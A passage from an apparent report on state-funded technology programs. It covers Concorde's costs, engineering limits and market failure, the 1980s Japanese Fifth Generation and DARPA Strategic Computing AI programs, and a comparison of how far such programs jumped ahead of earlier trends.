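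Meanwhile, the estimated cost of development kept rising. The first five rows come from Hansard (1974) and the last from Hansard (1976).

| Date of estimate | Total, in millions of pounds | In 1962 prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | 150–170 | 150–170 |
| 1964 | 275 | 250 |
| January 1970 | 730 | 478 |
| October 1970 | 825 | 523 |
| December 1973 | 1,065 | 575 |
| March 1976 | 1,154 | |

Inflation and exchange rates account for a little over half of the increase in Concorde's cost up to 1973. In real terms the cost rose about 3.6 times. The technology minister, Tony Benn, attributed this rise in Hansard (1969) partly to design changes and partly to underestimating the time and effort needed. At the 1962 exchange rate, £575 million was about $1.6 billion, roughly a fifteenth of the cost of Apollo.

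Concorde was also late. The partners planned a first flight in 1966 and airline service in 1970, according to The Engineer's *This week in 1962*, but it first flew in March 1969 and entered service in January 1976. The manufacturers built twenty aircraft, six of them for development, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *When Concorde first took flight*. The development cost alone came to about £82 million for each of the fourteen that airlines flew.

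### Drag, fuel, heat and noise

Pressure waves travel at the speed of sound, so they run ahead of a slow aircraft and the air begins to part before the aircraft arrives. Near the speed of sound, about 573 knots at cruising height, the waves pile up into shock waves, thin layers in which the pressure jumps. Creating shock waves takes energy, so drag climbs steeply above about Mach 0.85, which is why ordinary jets cruise at about that speed.

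A long, thin aircraft makes weaker shocks, but the penalty is still large. At Mach 2, Concorde's wings produced about 7 tonnes of lift for each tonne of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747 at its own cruising speed. Concorde's engines made up some of the difference. Its speed helped compress the incoming air, and the engines turned about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into useful work, against roughly 30 percent for the first 747s. The fuel needed to move a tonne of aircraft one kilometer depends on the product of these two figures, so Concorde used

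(17 × 0.30) / (7 × 0.40) ≈ 1.8 times as much as a 747.

A fully loaded Concorde weighed about 185 tonnes at takeoff, including 96 tonnes of fuel and 79 for the empty aircraft, which left less than 11 for people and baggage. If the empty aircraft had been 5 percent heavier, it would have lost more than a third of its payload. A full tank held nearly a tonne of fuel per passenger, and an Atlantic crossing used roughly four times as much fuel per person as a full 747.

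The slender wings also gave little lift at low speed, so Concorde had to take off at about 220 knots, with afterburners that sprayed extra fuel into the exhaust. This made it very loud around airports.

Heat set the top speed. Air that comes to rest against the nose of an aircraft reaches a temperature of

T × (1 + 0.2 M²)

where M is the Mach number and T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins, about 217 at cruising height.

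| Speed | Air temperature at the nose |
|---|---|
| Mach 0.85 (ordinary airliners) | −25°C |
| Mach 2.0 (Concorde) | 117°C |
| Mach 2.2 (Concorde as planned in 1962) | 153°C |
| Mach 2.7 (Boeing's planned airliner) | 259°C |
| Mach 3.2 (A-12) | 387°C |

Concorde's designers chose aluminum alloys, which weaken if they spend thousands of hours much above 120°C, so they accepted a cruising speed of about Mach 2. A faster airliner would have needed titanium, which had caused Lockheed so much trouble on the A-12. Even at Mach 2, a passenger on Concorde's last flight found the windows warm, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde* (2026).

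Engineers had no remedy for the sonic boom. The shock waves from different parts of a supersonic aircraft merge into two as they spread downwards, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people on the ground hear them as a thunderclap. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole route, over a strip that can be 80 kilometers wide. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the country. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom. Other countries imposed similar bans, which left Concorde with ocean routes, and it lacked the range to cross the Pacific nonstop.

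### Was Concorde nineteen years ahead?

AI Impacts compiled a series of the fastest Atlantic crossings by people. It took the early speeds from a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages, and those from 1841 to 1909 from the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner. Aircraft held every record from 1919 onwards. AI Impacts did not verify the data. Apart from the SR-71's 1974 crossing, it found these jumps of ten years or more.

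| Year | Craft | Knots | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy bomber, first non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |

The largest jump, between Columbus's first and second voyages, probably had little to do with technology, because he was looking for land on the first and knew where to go on the second. The 1919 flight was a fundamental change in the means of crossing. It was about 80 knots faster than the best liners, whose record had been rising by only about 0.2 knots a year, so the gain equaled 361 years of progress, less the ten that had passed. Concorde gained nearly seven times as many knots, but this equaled far fewer years of progress because aircraft had been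 improving so quickly.

The researchers checked whether the fifteen-year gap in the records before Concorde could explain its jump. A type of aircraft from 1965 set the subsonic record in 1979. Even if it had flown at that speed in 1965, they say, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead.

It may seem odd that filling the gap does not shrink the jump. Suppose the record rose by 16 knots a year from 500 knots in 1958, as in the estimate for the A-12, and the missing flight averaged 550 knots in 1965. Concorde's lead would then be

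(1,035 − 550) / 16 − 8 ≈ 22 years

because 550 knots in 1965 is itself below the trend, which had reached 612. To bring the lead under ten years, the missing flight would have needed about 750 knots, well above the speed of sound. Only another supersonic crossing could do that. AI Impacts did not find one, but said it could not rule one out.

In May 1961 a B-58, an American bomber, flew from New York to Paris in about 3 hours 20 minutes, refueling in the air and averaging some 946 knots. That was about 25 years ahead of the speed trend. Concorde was 89 knots faster, a gain worth less than six years of progress on the trend, but it came twelve years later, so it was not ahead of the trend. Measured from the B-58, the secret A-12's lead in 1965 also shrinks, from about 60 years to about 35. Concorde is a jump only in a series restricted to airliners.

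### What most passengers got

Record flights are a poor guide to how fast people usually traveled. The New York to London times below come from AeroCorner's *How fast did Concorde fly*, and the speeds are calculated from those times and the article's distance of 3,442 miles.

| Flight | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Concorde record, February 1996 | 2 h 53 min | 1,037 knots |
| Typical Concorde flight | about 3 h 30 min | 855 knots |
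| Subsonic record, Boeing 747, 2020 | 4 h 56 min | 606 knots |
| Scheduled flight in 2026 | 7 h 30 min | 399 knots |

The scheduled time includes taxiing, and the 747 had a very strong tailwind. Even so, the scheduled trip takes about 2.6 times as long as Concorde's 1996 record flight, which is still the fastest crossing by a passenger plane (Michigan Public, 2023).

Concorde barely changed the average speed of passengers crossing the North Atlantic. In a typical year of the 1990s, British Airways flew two round trips a day to New York and Air France flew one. With every seat full, Concorde would have carried about 220,000 of the roughly 40 million passengers who crossed that year, or about half a percent. That would have raised the average speed by two or three knots, about as much as the earlier trend added in two months.

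The fare kept 99 percent of passengers off Concorde. In 1997 a round trip between New York and London on Concorde cost about $8,000, more than thirty times the cheapest scheduled ticket. It saved about eight hours in total, so compared with the cheapest ticket, a Concorde passenger paid nearly $1,000 for each hour saved. Many Concorde passengers would otherwise have flown first class, so they paid a much smaller premium, but there were too few of them to fill a large fleet.

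Most passengers gained from the big subsonic jet, which became much cheaper per seat without becoming faster. Airliners today cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which began crossing the Atlantic in 1958.

### The Soviet and American rivals

The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. It looked like Concorde, was also built of aluminum, and had a similar top speed. Its early engines needed afterburners even to cruise at Mach 2, which cut its range and made the cabin extremely noisy. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973. Aeroflot began weekly passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, in November 1977. It stopped them in June 1978, after 55 flights, following another crash on a test flight.

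The Tu-144 did not face two of Concorde's problems, because the Soviet government could allow sonic booms over its own thinly populated land and Aeroflot did not have to make a profit. It still failed sooner than Concorde, so regulation and commercial pressure cannot fully explain why supersonic travel did not spread.

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, partly in response to Concorde. Boeing won the contract with a titanium design that would carry at least 250 passengers at Mach 2.7. The extra seats would have spread the cost over more passengers, but an aircraft larger and hotter than Concorde was harder to build. Boeing first designed wings that swung back in flight, then abandoned them because they were too heavy. Airlines reserved more than a hundred of the aircraft. The government was paying most of the development cost, and Congress ended the funding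 in March 1971 amid worries about money, noise and the ozone layer, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

In January 1969 the British government's view was that Concorde should succeed commercially if it came at the right price and kept its lead over Boeing's aircraft (Hansard, 1969). Boeing's aircraft never flew, but the airlines still did not buy Concorde. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, before the overland ban took effect, and the jump in oil prices that autumn made such a fuel-intensive aircraft even less attractive.

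### Retirement and the return to subsonic speed

British Airways took over Concorde's running costs from the government in 1984 and earned an operating profit because the British and French governments had already paid to develop the aircraft. No manufacturer could have sold new Concordes on those terms, and production had ended by 1980.

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal while taking off from Paris. A tire burst, and a piece of it struck the wing, causing a fuel leak and a fire. The crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground. The fleet returned to service in November 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks had cut demand for air travel. Air France and British Airways retired it in 2003, which AOPA's *Last flight of the Concorde* attributes partly to the crash and partly to the weaker demand. The aircraft were also old, and so small a fleet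 was expensive to maintain.

No airliner has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Concorde's gain in speed was neither an early arrival nor a level shift. If airliner speeds had kept rising by 16 knots a year from 1958, they would have matched Concorde's 1,035 knots around 1992, but the subsonic fleet stayed at the speed it had reached by 1960. The gain then disappeared when Concorde retired. *Flight*'s confident forecast of 1962 was wrong, because without Concorde the supersonic airliner was probably not certain to come, and it might never have come at all.

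### Supersonic projects and rules in 2026

The American company Boom Supersonic is developing an airliner called Overture. Its *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 60 to 80 seats, a speed of Mach 1.7, a range of 4,250 nautical miles, and 130 orders and pre-orders. At Mach 1.7 the air at the nose reaches about 69°C, so heat is much less of a problem than it was for Concorde. The company has raised nearly $1 billion and plans to pay for the rest of the development by selling gas turbines for data centers, according to Aerospace America. In November, engineers first ran the engine core that the turbine and the airliner will share, as Kardoudi (2026) reports in *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*. The company aims to make its first deliveries in 2029, but the chief executive of United Airlines, one of its customers, said in October that "it's going to take longer" (EconoTimes).

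American rules on supersonic flight are changing faster than the aircraft. In July 2026 the FAA published a proposal to replace the 1973 ban with a limit on the sonic boom. It would let airlines fly at any speed over land if the pressure jump at the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's was about 1.9, or about 17 times that limit. A presidential order gives the agency until 6 June 2027 to finish the noise standard. AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight* reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill with a similar aim in March. A Senate committee approved the bill in July.

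An aircraft can meet such a limit by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels at about 573 knots in the cold air at cruising height but about 661 knots near the ground, and the warmer air bends the shock waves back upwards. If the aircraft stays below 661 knots, the boom never reaches the ground. In still air that allows about Mach 1.15, which is roughly a third faster than ordinary airliners but much slower than Concorde.

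NASA is testing an experimental aircraft, the X-59, whose long nose and careful shape keep the shock waves from merging into a loud boom. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). Aviation Week reported that a week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions for its planned noise tests. The X-59 carries only a pilot, and Overture, if it enters service, will cruise more slowly than Concorde did, so Concorde's 1996 record will probably stand.

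## State programs for machine intelligence in the 1980s

Two state programs of the 1980s had willing customers but did not produce the technology they sought, whereas Concorde flew much as its engineers intended but found too few buyers. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost roughly $400 million. The American Strategic Computing program ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost over $1 billion, according to War on the Rocks. Both governments wanted computers that could reason and understand people, and set deadlines for developing them.

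### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced its plan for a fifth generation of computers at a Tokyo conference in October 1981. Computer makers defined the first four generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, simple chips, and chips with many thousands of transistors. Fifth-generation machines would draw conclusions from stored knowledge, and people would speak to them in ordinary language. Officials hoped Japanese companies would lead the industry instead of following IBM.

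The ministry set up an institute in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi, a computer scientist from a state laboratory. Computer makers lent it most of its researchers, about forty at first and roughly a hundred later. The ministry paid for nearly all the work, which it divided into three stages over ten years.

Fuchi bet on logic programming. Instead of step-by-step instructions, the programmer writes facts and rules, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z", and the computer answers questions by matching them against these facts and rules. Each match is one logical inference. Many matches are independent, so Fuchi expected a machine with hundreds of processors to make them at the same time. Computers of 1981 performed 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and the target was 100 million to 1 billion.

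The institute's largest machine had 512 processors and passed 100 million inferences a second in 1992, the bottom of the project's target range. But the researchers had largely set aside the early goals for speech and pictures. Their parallel language also gave up the automatic search for alternative answers that had made logic programming attractive, because tracking many alternatives across hundreds of processors took too many computing resources. Programmers had to organize the search themselves. The institute demonstrated programs for legal reasoning and for comparing proteins, but no company turned the machines into a successful product.

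### The American answer

Washington took the announcement seriously because Japanese companies were already beating American ones in memory chips. Jack Schwartz, who later ran the computing office of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), thought officials had sold Strategic Computing to Congress in the hysteria over the Fifth Generation. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the program, also points to the Reagan military buildup and to advances in chip design that made the goal look reachable.

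DARPA's October 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, set out three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, each was meant to appeal to a different service. For these applications, researchers would develop vision, speech recognition, language understanding and expert systems, and run them on new parallel computers. Expert systems are programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from human specialists.

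DARPA based the budget on head counts. It wanted about ten technology groups and five to ten application groups, each with at least 100 professionals, and estimated that this would cost nearly $150 million a year. That is $75,000 to $100,000 a person. It asked for $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986.

The program's two founders disagreed about how it should work. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund basic technology and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted to name specific applications and set dates for them, to focus the research and persuade Congress. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Kahn thought it was something of a fool's errand to name applications in advance. Cooper's approach got the money, but it also meant that engineers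 began building the applications at the same time as researchers began inventing the technology for them.

### Teaching a vehicle to follow a road

DARPA wanted a vehicle that could cross up to 50 kilometers of open country and move at up to 60 kilometers an hour. In August 1984, the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build it.

DARPA's planners knew how much computing this would take. They described a university robot that needed 15 minutes of calculation for each meter it moved down a corridor. A vehicle at 60 kilometers an hour covers 16.7 meters a second, so computers would have to be

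900 seconds × 16.7 ≈ 15,000 times as fast.

One section of the plan estimates that the vision system would need 1 trillion operations a second, and another estimates 10 to 100 billion. Affordable machines at the time performed less than 100 million. The planned computers also had to fit in 6 to 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

The deadlines were equally ambitious. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle program, asked vision researchers for a reasonable schedule, found it too conservative and "added twenty percent". When the researchers objected, Kelly compromised, but they still thought the revised schedule was too hard.

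| Date | Test | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set in 1983 | Roads and open country | up to 60 km/h |
| May 1985 | One kilometer of nearly straight paved road | 3.5 km/h on average |
| November 1985 | Straight road, sharp curve and turnaround | up to 10 km/h |
| November 1987 | Paved road, with some obstacles | 20 km/h at most, 14 on average |

The vehicle was a white box on eight wheels, with a video camera and later a laser scanner. Its first computers were ordinary commercial ones. The software found the edges of the road in each picture and steered between them, but the pictures changed with the weather and the time of day. Mud and shadows caused errors, as did the low fall sun glittering off polished pebbles in the pavement. The first road-following method sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second worked only on flat ground, and the third failed on curves.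 The fourth handled hills and curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

Engineers preparing for public demonstrations had little time to try new research. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. DARPA had also signed the vision researchers late. MIT got its contract in August 1985, three months after the first demonstration, and the special parallel computers reached the vehicle only in the summer of 1987.

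That summer, software from Hughes drove the vehicle cross-country around gullies and rocks, on a route it had chosen from a digital map. No autonomous vehicle had done this before. In November the vehicle met its speed target for the year, and the next day a review panel visited the site. DARPA then dropped the remaining milestones and, in April 1988, canceled the project. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the vehicle had reached a third of the speed in the 1983 plan. The Army, its intended customer, had shown little interest.

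Other teams did better on easier roads. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns's group had a van drive itself at 96 kilometers an hour on an empty stretch of autobahn in 1987. Its modest computers examined only small patches of each picture, using a model of how the van and road should move to predict where the edges would appear. Carnegie Mellon University also built its own test vehicle with Strategic Computing money, partly because it was so hard to get time on Martin Marietta's. A successor from the early 1990s, steered by a neural network (a program that learns from examples), reached 62 miles (100 kilometers) an hour on the highway. A later vehicle needed only a notebook computer.

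A smooth highway is much simpler than open country, so these results do not show that DARPA's full goal was within reach in 1987. Robots first drove a long desert course in 2005, in a race that DARPA held for a $2 million prize. The winner covered 212 kilometers at about 31 kilometers an hour, using lasers and satellite positioning to avoid much of the vision problem. In DARPA's race a year earlier, no vehicle had gone more than 12 kilometers.

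### Speech and expert systems

Speech recognition came much closer to its targets. DARPA wanted a system by 1988 that could recognize sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary after adapting to the speaker. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a 1,000-word system that worked for any speaker and got 95 percent of words right, though it took ten times as long as the speech. An error rate of 5 percent is still high for military orders, since a ten-word sentence would be entirely correct only about 60 percent of the time. The target for 1992 was 10,000 words with natural grammar. By 1993 the best research systems could transcribe newspaper sentences read aloud, with a 20,000-word vocabulary, but got a little over one word in ten wrong.

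Speech researchers had a method that improved with more data and faster computers. They estimated from recordings how likely each sound was to follow another, and relied on these statistics for the details. DARPA also tested every laboratory on the same material, so everyone could see which changes helped.

DARPA hoped to move expert systems from about 2,000 rules, applied at 50 to 100 a second, to 30,000 rules applied at 12,000 a second. It also paid two companies to build general-purpose expert-system tools, which Roland and Shiman conclude failed. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, later conceded that the first ones were narrow and brittle. Adding rules did not give the systems common sense, and knowledge collected for one task rarely helped with another.

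Specialized systems could still be useful. The Navy installed one at its Pacific headquarters in Hawaii in 1986 to track which ships were ready for duty. By 1987 the system did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours. Naval officers had helped define the job and tested each version, whereas nobody in the Army had asked for the land vehicle.

### Special machines against ordinary chips

Both governments paid for unusual computers because they expected ordinary ones to improve too slowly. DARPA's planners thought that better circuits would speed up conventional single-processor machines by only 20 to 30 percent a year, but microprocessors improved by about 50 percent a year from the mid-1980s. A special machine that started out ten times as fast as an ordinary one would have kept its lead for 9 to 13 years under DARPA's assumption, but for less than six at the actual rate. Designers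 needed several of those years to build the machine and write software for it.

DARPA planned to buy 25 to 40 Lisp machines a year for its researchers. These were workstations built to run Lisp, the main language of American AI research. Their market collapsed around 1987, because cheaper general-purpose workstations had become fast enough. General-purpose hardware also caught up with Fuchi's logic processors. Each processor ran somewhat under a million inferences a second, and by the early 1990s good compilers got roughly that speed from ordinary chips.

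Parallel computing did better. The Connection Machine, built by Thinking Machines, had up to 65,536 simple processors. By 1988 its second model could sustain 2 to 10 billion calculations a second on large problems that suited it. The best conventional supercomputer that year, the Cray Y-MP, peaked at about 2.7 billion, up from 0.4 billion for Cray's best in 1983. At that rate of growth, the Connection Machine was at most about three and a half years ahead of the trend. DARPA had hoped for a trillion operations a second within about a decade, and an American government laboratory passed that mark in late 1996, using a machine built from thousands of ordinary Intel processors.

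### Why the programs fell short

According to War on the Rocks, computing power was the key limit on AI at the time, and a calculation for the vehicle supports this. At 50 percent growth a year, the 15,000-fold improvement it needed would take about 24 years, from 1983 to 2007, close to the date of the desert race. The match is partly luck, because the winning car relied on other sensors, but it shows roughly how far 1983 computers were from what the vehicle needed.

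DARPA could not have closed that gap with more money. By the formula for research effort, fitting 24 years of chip progress into ten would have taken nearly six times the whole industry's effort if λ is 0.5, and about 80 times if λ is 0.2. An IBM official told Schwartz that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. Strategic Computing spent about $100 million a year in total. Even if all of it had gone into chips and raised the world's effort by a tenth, chips would have been only about six months further ahead after ten years. Using many processors at once could make up for slow chips, but the resulting machines were too big for a vehicle. The Connection Machine was a cube about 1.5 meters on a side, at least eight times the volume DARPA had allowed.

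More computing power would probably not have rescued expert systems, because the problem was their method. When Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, he compared pursuing AI with existing ideas to rowing to the Moon. Without the right idea, he said, "you can't create it by a crash program". He cut the AI and robotics budget from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 and favored parallel computers. The cuts were not entirely fair, since he also told Carnegie Mellon's speech researchers that he saw no improvement, despite three years of measurable progress. But he increased DARPA's speech budget and began funding work on neural networks, which the program had neglected. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, but in the 1980s researchers had neither the data nor the computers to train large ones, so the lack of a working method was partly a lack of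 computing power.

Some insiders blame the budget and the management. The program received $68 million in 1985 instead of $95 million, and about $104 million in usable funds in 1986 instead of $150 million. Congress was cutting the deficit, and part of the chip work had moved to missile defense. The parallel-computer budget for 1986 fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, which delayed machines that the applications needed. DARPA had seven directors or acting directors between 1983 and 1993, and by the end of 1985 nearly everyone who had planned the program had left.

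Instability slowed the American work and wasted some of it, but Japan's experience is evidence that it was not the main reason the work fell short. Fuchi ran the Japanese institute for all ten years, with steady funding and a single technical plan, and the project still missed its larger goals. It did not produce a machine that could converse or reason about everyday matters.

Politics affected which failures people noticed. Cooper needed dramatic applications to win over Congress, and Japanese officials needed a vision grand enough to unite rival companies. With more modest goals, the Navy's planning system and a 1,000-word speech recognizer would have looked like solid results. The targets also led Martin Marietta's engineers to choose safe methods that would pass the next demonstration over better ones that might fail in public. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests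 that many of the goals were premature. That fits vision and general reasoning, but not speech or parallel computing, which were ready for more funding.

### What the money left behind

Defenders of Strategic Computing point first to the people it trained. DARPA estimated that by the fall of 1988 the program had helped to award 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science. The program also supported a service that put many researchers' chip designs on one silicon wafer, so that a university group could have its own chip made without paying for a whole production run. Fuchi's institute also trained researchers, who returned to their companies, and in 1992 the ministry offered the institute's software free to anyone.

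The value of these programs is hard to measure, because nobody knows what the same people would have done otherwise. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web at about the same time with almost no money, and wonders what Strategic Computing might have achieved by funding networks instead of AI. The comparison is a little unfair, since the web ran on the internet, which grew out of an earlier DARPA network, but it does show that the big programs did not pick the decade's most important development in computing.

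Neither program ended abruptly. Around 1990 DARPA began moving its effort into a wider federal program for high-performance computing, which continued the work on parallel machines but applied them to scientific problems such as weather prediction instead of machine intelligence. Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994, but parallel computing survived in supercomputers built from ordinary processors. Speech research continued, using DARPA's shared tests. In 1992 the Army joined a new program for driverless vehicles. The same year, Japan's trade ministry started another ten-year project, this time with neural networks among its methods.

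## What the programs have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases, from radar to the machine-intelligence programs of the 1980s, with the Manhattan Project. The last column gives the outcome that fits best: no break in the trend, early arrival, a level shift or a change of slope. A question mark means the entry is weak.

| Program | Peak cost, share of national output | Go-ahead to result | Measure | Jump, in years | Nearest rival | Afterwards | Outcome |
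|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 0.4% | 3 years | energy per kilogram of explosive | 7,000 | Germany, far behind | another thousandfold gain by 1960 | change of slope |
| Microwave radar | 0.02%? | 1.5 years | power of 10 cm tubes | 1 to 28? | Britain, level | industry and Cold War laboratories carried on | early arrival? |
| Penicillin | 0.01%? | 3 years | monthly output | 4? | Britain, 2 years behind | drug companies kept expanding | early arrival |
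| V-2 | 0.3%? | 6 years | altitude | 22 to 120? | Goddard, 2 years behind in 1938 | the victors hired its engineers | change of slope? |
| Intercontinental missile | 0.2%? | 3 years | Atlantic crossing speed | 500 | United States, 15 months behind | speed hit a ceiling | early arrival |
| A-12 | 0.03%? | 5 years | Atlantic crossing speed | 35? | no aircraft as fast | no faster jet | early arrival? |
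| Apollo | 0.7% | 8 years | distance of people from Earth | 19 to 1,950? | Soviet Union, over 5 years behind on landing | no return for 53 years | early arrival |
| Concorde | 0.1%? | 13 years | airliner crossing speed | 19 | Soviet Tu-144, level | retired in 2003 | none, since the gain vanished |
| 1980s machine intelligence | 0.002%? | 10 years, main goals missed | computing speed | 0 to 3.5? | ordinary chips | work moved to other programs | no break |

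Only the cost shares for the bomb and Apollo are published. The others are peak spending, often guessed from a total, divided by approximate national output. The missile figure covers only the American program. For the V-2 and Apollo, the smaller jump is measured against an exponential trend and the larger against a straight line. The two radar figures differ because they use different earlier tubes to define the trend.

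The programs differed greatly in size. Apollo took about seventy times as large a share of national output as the penicillin plants did. The programs also differed in how far they jumped ahead of earlier trends, from no jump at all to 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The size of a jump does not indicate how much time a program saved, because most rivals were only a few years behind. Penicillin would probably have come two to five years later without the American program, and long-range rockets up to ten years later without the German one.

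### Why some jumps are so large

The bomb, the Moon flight and the intercontinental missile made the largest jumps. Each had to pass a physical minimum, such as the critical mass for a chain reaction, to succeed at all, so nobody could have advanced in small steps on those measures.

Comparing two measures of the same machine rules out the explanation that these were simply the best programs, because the money, people and organization are the same for both measures. The figures below are years of progress ahead of a straight-line trend.

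| Program | Measure with a built-in minimum | Ordinary measure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet R-7 missile | Atlantic crossing speed: 500 | range: 46 |
| A-12 | Atlantic crossing speed: 35 | airspeed: under 2 |
| Apollo | distance from Earth: 1,950 | payload to low orbit: 70 |

The measure with the minimum gives a jump more than ten times as large in all three cases.

AI Impacts found a similar pattern in a much wider set of technologies. Four of the ten events that Grace judged both large and robust came from three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Trends in the size of some object averaged more than five discontinuities each, compared with about two for trends in general. Trends in product features had far more discontinuities than other trends, and also more large ones (2 per trend, compared with 0.3). Grace also found that measures of useful but secondary features had discontinuities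 more often than measures of overall performance.

The size of an advance can depend on how it is measured. The first Atlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, could carry a 140-character message far faster than a ship, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace estimates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Governments also choose goals partly for effect, and a Moon landing was bound to look more dramatic than a rocket with a slightly larger payload. Some of the jump therefore came from the choice of goal rather than from the spending.

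### Discoveries that nobody had used

Programs generally went fastest when somebody had already made the key discovery but few people had exploited it. The Radiation Laboratory started with a working magnetron and had a radar in a bomber about four months later. Lockheed got the U-2, built mostly from known technology, into the air in a third of the time the A-12 took. Fleming had discovered penicillin thirteen years before the Peoria laboratory began work on it. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, attributes about ten years of delay largely to skepticism, misunderstanding and disagreement about penicillin's chemistry and medical value.

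*History of Concurrency* (Foote, 1986), a US Air Force thesis on hurried weapons programs, describes an extreme example from the First World War. In 1917 an American admiral told the engineer Elmer Sperry Jr. to build depth charges, underwater bombs for attacking submarines. Asked what they looked like, the admiral said he didn't know. The British navy already had them, and Sperry made more than 500 in under four months.

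Concorde doesn't fit this pattern, because a fast program needs urgency as well as an existing discovery. An American bomber had crossed the Atlantic at nearly Concorde's speed in 1961, yet the airliner took thirteen years to enter service. No war set a deadline, two governments had to agree on decisions, and an airliner must carry passengers safely for thousands of hours.

An unused discovery is also much easier to recognize in hindsight. Korzekwa found that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work until somebody succeeded. Few of the researchers racing to build the first laser expected the winning design to work, and some Manhattan Project scientists thought the bomb would fail completely. In 1941 many chemists thought growing mold was the wrong way to make penicillin. An official choosing projects in advance would have had trouble telling penicillin from expert systems,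 which also had enthusiastic supporters and some early successes.

### When something essential was missing

Extra money lets a program try more approaches at once. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, models this by assuming that each approach has the same chance p of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N approaches works is then

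1 − (1 − p)^N

If each approach independently has a 5 percent chance of success, trying sixty gives a 95 percent chance that at least one will work. A program with enough money to try many approaches can therefore be likely to succeed even when each one will probably fail.

That reasoning fails if every approach depends on the same missing technology. Thirty-nine American laboratories worked on synthesizing penicillin during the war. If each had had an independent 5 percent chance of finding a practical process, there would have been an 86 percent chance that at least one would succeed. None did. Each laboratory's chance may have been much lower than 5 percent, but they also all faced the same obstacle, because the known techniques destroyed the molecule. The 1980s vehicle had a similar problem, since every method of steering it needed far more computing power than it could carry.

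Trying several approaches helps when one of them can work. The Manhattan Project funded several ways of enriching uranium. German physicists wrongly concluded in 1941 that graphite would not work in a reactor, apparently because their samples contained impurities, and Foote reports that nobody checked the result independently. The German effort then depended on a small, unreliable supply of heavy water from Norway, and by the end of the war it still resembled the early committee stage of the American one. Foote thinks this was partly because Germany had no central office with the authority to verify results.

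Scherer notes that when one organization runs all the approaches, they tend to follow its leaders' ideas. Promising but unconventional approaches are then never tried, and the extra attempts add less than the formula suggests. Japan's Fifth Generation institute had a single technical plan, so it had little protection if it had picked the wrong method.

### The first working version

Korzekwa argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always bad. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Designers trying to reach a milestone usually sacrifice everything that does not help them get there. Later versions improve quickly, partly because the first leaves so many easy improvements to make. The maximum intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between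 1800 and 1945, but every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960.

The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception. Its builders needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and they had very little uranium or plutonium to experiment with, so they had to solve many practical problems before they could test the basic principle. Korzekwa thinks scientists would probably have built at least one useless test device first without those pressures. This complements the argument that physics made even a crude bomb powerful, since such a bomb could still have been too large for an aircraft.

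Other crash programs had mixed success at skipping the poor early versions of a technology. The Saturn V worked on its first flight, but the V-2 and the R-7 were poor weapons.

Skipping or hiding early versions also makes jumps on the chart larger. Suppose engineers would normally demonstrate a poor machine in year two and a good one in year five, raising the record in two steps. If a secret program reveals only the good machine, the same five years of work produce a single, larger jump.

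Korzekwa's evidence is informal. The examples are mostly technologies that people had suggested as possible discontinuities. Korzekwa estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the article's four patterns is mostly wrong.

### Who paid afterwards

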